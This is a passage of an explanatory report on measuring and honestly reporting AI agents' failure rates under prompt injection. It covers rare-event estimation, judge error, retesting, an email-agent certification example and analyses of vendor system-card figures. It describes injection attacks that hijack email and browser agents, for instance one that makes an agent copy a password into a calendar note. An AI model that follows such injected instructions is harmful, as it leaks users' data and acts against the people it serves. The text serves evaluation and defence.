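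Even an accurate estimate for one query may be little help in predicting the failure rate of another. When another model reworded the request behind the estimate of five in a trillion, the most harmful of 25 versions had an estimated probability of 0.15%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, rewording the same request raised the estimate from zero to 14%. Angell and colleagues used extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and their forecasts from 30% of 7,725 rewordings agreed well with results from the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides, and the result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new requests.

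The method also requires access to the model's weights. An email company that rents its model would need the provider to run the test.

### Searching for rare inputs

The company's failure rate depends on both which email arrives and the randomness in the agent's response. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated the effect of the input by using models that always pick the most likely next token. They tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make three very small models pick a particular token, choosing tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run a model 65,536 times, and they used about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities.

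Importance sampling, which chose inputs that made the token more likely, did best in these tests. But it has to find some inputs that trigger the behaviour, and Wu and Hilton warn that the estimate will probably be zero when that search is too hard. A zero from a failed search is weaker evidence than random trials with no failures, which give an upper bound on the failure rate.

Their main alternative, which avoids the search, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so that n records give n² artificial cases. Combining them this way treats the two parts as independent, although the method only makes them uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare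 events.

They propose multilevel splitting instead, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The method keeps the cases closest to failure, copies them, varies the copies slightly, and repeats until some cases fail. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's activations using a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, so the estimate is unbiased only to the extent that this distribution is accurate for extreme cases.

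Which method did better depended on how heavily low estimates were penalized. When high and low estimates were penalized equally, multilevel splitting beat the older shortcut on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When low estimates were penalized much more heavily, the shortcut could do better because it tended to overestimate. The heavier penalties are appropriate for a safety claim, but a tendency to overestimate is not a bound with known coverage. For a real agent, the company could test either method on milder failures that occur about once in 1,000 emails, which is often enough to measure by counting. A method that fails this test should not be trusted to estimate one-in-a-million failure rates, but one that passes could still be wrong at rates that low.

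### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without guarantees. For a single prompt, they offer a lower bound on the probability of harm that needs no confidence level. They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, and the model supplies each branch's probability. A search follows branches that seem likely to become harmful. Whenever the judge flags a partial response, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total. This assumes that no later text can make the response harmless again.

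Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability, though a poor search makes the bound less useful. In one experiment, the search generated 1,000 tokens for a question about explosives and showed that Llama 3.2 3B would give a flagged answer with a probability of at least 0.4 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answer, and its 95% interval ran from zero to 5.2%. For a question about robbing a bank, the lower bound reached 1.3 in a million at one setting, which is enough to disprove a claim that the probability for that prompt is below one in a million.

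The guarantee covers the calculation, not whether the judge labels responses correctly. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a short list of forbidden words, and some of the flagged responses began with warnings about safety or the law. People should therefore read the responses behind a bound before relying on it. A long run of ordinary sampling would provide another check. If its upper confidence limit were well below the supposedly certain lower bound, that would suggest a mistake in the calculation.

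A lower bound can refute a claim that the failure rate is low, but it can't certify one. In principle, the company could get a guaranteed upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. To certify a rate of one in a million, those responses would have to account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. That may be possible for an agent that only chooses between "forward" and "don't forward", but not for one that writes long replies, because even its most likely reply may have a tiny probability. The bound would also hold for only one email, so the company would still have to sample emails to make a claim about the rest.

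## Writing the claim and checking someone else's

The email company can now plan a complete certification for a target failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. The 5% permitted error has to cover both the risk that the judge is worse than its check suggested and the risk that a bad version of the agent passes a test by luck. Before the first test, the company reserves 2.5% for the judge and 1.25% each for the first test and one retest.

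### Checking the judge and setting the number of trials

The judge is a program that inspects the mailbox after every trial, plus people who review whatever the program flags. An outside auditor checks the program and reviewers together on 36 attacks known to have succeeded, each from a different seed and drawn from the same mix of methods as the test. These attacks succeeded against an older version of the agent with its filters off, and people found them by reading its responses without the program's help. If that version failed on one email in ten, finding 36 meant reading about 360 responses. The auditor mixes the 36 with failed attacks and doesn't tell the reviewers which are which.

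If the judge catches all 36, its sensitivity is at least 90% at 97.5% confidence, because a judge that catches only 90% of failures would get all 36 with probability 0.9³⁶, or 2.25%. With 35 known failures that probability would be 2.503%, slightly above the 2.5% limit. Even a judge that catches 99% of failures passes this check only 70% of the time, and the company can't retry with another 36 without using up more of the permitted error. It could instead state in the plan that after one miss, the lower bound on sensitivity falls to 85% and each test needs 511 clean trials.

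With all 36 caught, the judge flags an agent that fails 1% of the time in at least 0.9% of trials, so the company needs

n ≥ ln 0.0125 / ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.01) = 484.7,

or 485 clean trials in each test. Each precaution adds some trials to the 299 of the simplest case:

| What the plan allows for | Permitted error per test | Clean trials per test |
|---|---|---|
| One test and a perfect judge | 5% | 299 |
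| Half of the error reserved for the judge | 2.5% | 368 |
| One retest as well | 1.25% | 437 |
| A judge that may miss one failure in ten | 1.25% | 485 |

The sections on errors in judging and on retesting derive these steps. All 485 emails must be independent seeds. The company's attack program writes a new email for each trial, so this costs almost nothing, but two sets of 485 written by experts at $20 a seed would cost $19,400.

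An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 62% chance of passing each test. If the repair between the two tests doesn't change that rate, the agent has about an 85% chance of passing at least one of them. A company can raise the chance of passing each test to 84% by planning for 707 trials with one confirmed failure allowed.

### Running the two tests

Suppose the company freezes version 2.0 of the agent, and the auditor draws 485 emails and tests the agent on them. The program flags four trials and the reviewers confirm one, in which the agent copied a password into a calendar note, so version 2.0 fails. The auditor hands over the emails, which are now development data, and the team changes how the agent handles calendar entries. The auditor then draws 485 new emails and tests version 2.1. The program flags three trials, the reviewers confirm none, and the company can make its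 claim.

Someone who saw only the second log would compute an upper bound of 0.62% from zero failures in 485 trials. The company can't publish that figure, because it doesn't account for the failed first test or the failures the judge may have missed. If version 2.1 had failed too, the company would have had no permitted error left and could not have claimed 1% under this plan. Starting a new plan without mentioning the old one would amount to retesting until a version passed by chance.

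### The claim in full

The company could write:

> Fewer than 1% of injection emails from our attack program succeed against version 2.1 of our email agent, at 95% confidence. The program picks one of eight methods and one of fifty goals at random, with equal probability (see the appendix), writes a new email and puts it in a randomly chosen test mailbox, where the agent processes it once. None of 485 such emails succeeded. We had planned up to two tests, and version 2.0 failed the first, with one successful attack in 485. Software checked every mailbox, and reviewers read every case it flagged. In a blind check they caught all 36 known successful attacks, and our bound allows for successful attacks they may miss. An outside auditor drew the emails, and nobody who worked on version 2.1 saw them before the test. The claim does not cover other attack methods, attackers who learn from the agent's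 replies, the total risk from repeated attempts, or later versions.

A marketing department might prefer:

> Independent testing confirms that our agent blocks 100% of prompt injection attacks.

The second version of the claim uses the same log, but it changes "none of these 485" to "none" and "emails from our program" to "attacks". It also omits the version that failed. A claim can be short without being misleading. For example, "Fewer than 1% of attack emails of eight known kinds succeed against version 2.1 (95% confidence, no successes in 485 trials)" is short enough for a product page, if it links to the full text.

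Even the full claim is easy to misread, because 1% is an average over the program's emails. Three of the 400 combinations of method and goal could work every time without pushing the average above 1%. The 1% is also not the share of mailboxes that a given email would hijack. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. The company making the claim should therefore publish the results for each method and goal next to the average, though with about 60 emails per method they will be rough estimates.

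### A checklist for published figures

To check someone else's figure, a reader can work backwards through the same steps. The last column gives a suggested assumption for each item a report leaves out.

| Item | What the report should give | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Response, prompt, seed or campaign | Use the unit with the fewest trials |
| Number of trials | An exact count in that unit | Don't infer any bound |
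| Failures | A whole number in the same unit | Use the highest count that rounds to the percentage |
| Seeds and families | How many of each | Don't extend the result to new ideas or methods |
| Source of attacks | The rule for drawing them, or how people chose them | Apply the result only to the attacks used |
| Held out | Which prompts, seeds, families or authors the developers had not seen | Assume they had seen similar attacks |
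| Versions tested | Every test that could have led to the claim | Allow for ten, which raises a zero-failure bound by 77% |
| Judge error | How many known successes the judge caught | Treat the bound as one on flagged trials |
| Stopping rule | The number of trials planned | Treat the confidence level as too high |

A claim should first state its unit, meaning what counts as one trial, because the rest of the claim depends on it. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had a 0% success rate across 200 attempts. If those are 200 independent trials, the upper bound is 1.5%. If one attacker made all 200 attempts and learned from each, they are one campaign, and the upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed is 95%.

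Some claims don't include the numbers the checklist needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection, but gives no rate or count in that sentence. The executive summary of the model's system card is more careful. In it, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, so some tests may have shown no measurable improvement.

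### The reporting template and what developers disclose

Kaur proposes a longer form with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and type of harm before using a clean result in a safety argument. The developer would report the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the samples per prompt, the correlation between related trials, and an upper bound with and without an adjustment for that correlation. They would also report how often the attack procedure succeeds against a system known to be unsafe, and how much more successful known attack families are than held-out ones. Developers already have most of this data.

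One field holds the strongest claim the test supports, chosen from a list ordered by strength. When a 1% failure rate is compared with an acceptable rate of 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that the system is unsafe, 458 cut them to a tenth, and 915 cut them to a hundredth. With a perfect judge, the email company's 485 trials would support the second of these claims. With a judge that may miss one failure in ten, they cut the odds only to a ninth, just short of the tenth required.

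The template has no field for the judge's error rate, the number of earlier versions tested or the stopping rule, any of which can invalidate a clean result. It lets developers estimate the correlation from the run itself or use an upper bound, but they can't estimate it from a run with no failures, so they would have to use the bound. Kaur separately calls for registering categories, target rates, sampling and decision rules in advance, which covers part of this gap. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep held-out attacks and judge whether a test's design fits its claim.

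Published disclosures have fallen far short of this standard. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from the 2023 GPT-4 technical report to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Only one reported outcome had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, presumably Claude 2's four cases in 328 prompts. None of the nine included the information on correlation needed to interpret such a count.

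### Claude Fable 5.1 in a browser

Newer disclosures can be much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes a test of the model operating a web browser in 110 scenarios, each containing an injection attack, with ten attempts per scenario. The product's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, scan incoming data for injected instructions and block dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded. With the safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, across 10 scenarios.

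The card gives the number of attempts and the number of scenarios, so a reader can calculate an upper bound from either. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts gives 0.27%, and zero in 110 scenarios gives 2.7%, so only the first would support a claim of 1%. The bound from scenarios is safer to use because successes clustered in the results without safeguards. The 29 successes came from ten scenarios, but independent attempts would have spread them over about 26. Depending on how they were divided among the ten, the intra-cluster correlation was between 0.19 and 0.69. If it is the same with auto mode on, the beta-binomial model puts the upper bound per attempt between 0.5% and 1.3%, so the test may or may not support a 1% claim.

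The rest of the checklist gives a mixed picture:

- *Source of attacks.* Red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them unchanged on the newer ones. They are fixed attacks in scenarios that people selected, not random draws from a larger source.
- *Held out.* The scenarios never appeared in training. The card doesn't mention whether anyone used them to adjust the safeguards or to choose between versions.
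- *Judge.* A program checked whether each injection worked, which is better than asking a model, and staff confirmed by hand that the successful attacks were all of low severity. The card gives no figure for successes the program missed.
- *Stopping rule.* Ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios looks like a fixed design, but the card doesn't describe a plan made in advance.

The tested system also included more than one model. When a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology flags a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 11% of the attempts without safeguards and accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded roughly 17% of the time when it answered, against about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 did. If a stricter filter doubled the share of attempts sent to Opus 4.8, and the added attempts succeeded at the same rate, the overall rate would rise from 2.6% to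 about 4.4% without any change to Fable 5.1. A claim therefore has to name the filters and fallback models as part of the version.

If the 110 browser scenarios were independent draws from a larger population, the test supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that with auto mode on, these attacks would succeed at least once in ten attempts in fewer than 2.7% of such scenarios. To lower that limit to 1%, Anthropic would need 299 scenarios without a success. The result covers only fixed attacks. In a test of 40 coding scenarios reported in the same card, with scanning for injections switched on, an automated attacker succeeded at least once in 18. A version of the attacker with longer and more varied training succeeded in 36. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, since the attacker practised on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each, but it still means the browser result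 can't be read as general immunity.

The Decoder read an earlier result of this kind more generously. Its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. The article explains that the result depends on auto mode, but the headline omits this. The upper bound on the failure rate is 2.3%, or one vulnerable scenario in 44, so "solved" would be too strong even if nobody ever invented another attack.

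### Gemini 3.7 Flash on a shared benchmark

The Fable 5.1 card also reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. This was the lowest rate for any model from outside Anthropic.

This is a larger version of the benchmark in the Opus 5 card, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The card gives enough detail to recover a count of five successes in 7,124 attempts for Fable 5.1, but it gives only percentages for Gemini. Gemini's 9.2% must be an average of estimated chances of success rather than a simple share of scenarios, because 9.2% of 37 is 3.4. A reader can't put a proper upper bound on it without the number of attempts and the results for each scenario.

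The figure shows that some attacks in this collection work on Gemini, and it gives a rough idea of how often 15 attempts are enough. It can't support a claim of a low failure rate for new scenarios. No result on this benchmark could, because even a model that resisted every attack in all 37 scenarios would have an upper bound of 7.8% on its failure rate. The figure also doesn't describe attacks in general, because Gray Swan kept only the attacks from its public competitions that worked on many models.

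Comparing Gemini with Claude raises further problems. Anthropic's models ran with their standard filters but without special protection against injections. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may include such protection. Anthropic also left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models, which tend to do worse. Leaving them out is sensible, but it means that both the models and the attacks in the chart were selected.

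The benchmark also changes. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% in the September card, where Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and included answers from fallback models for the first time. Comparing the new Gemini figure with the old Opus 5 figure would make Gemini look 4.6 times as vulnerable, but the ratio is 1.9 on the same version of the benchmark.
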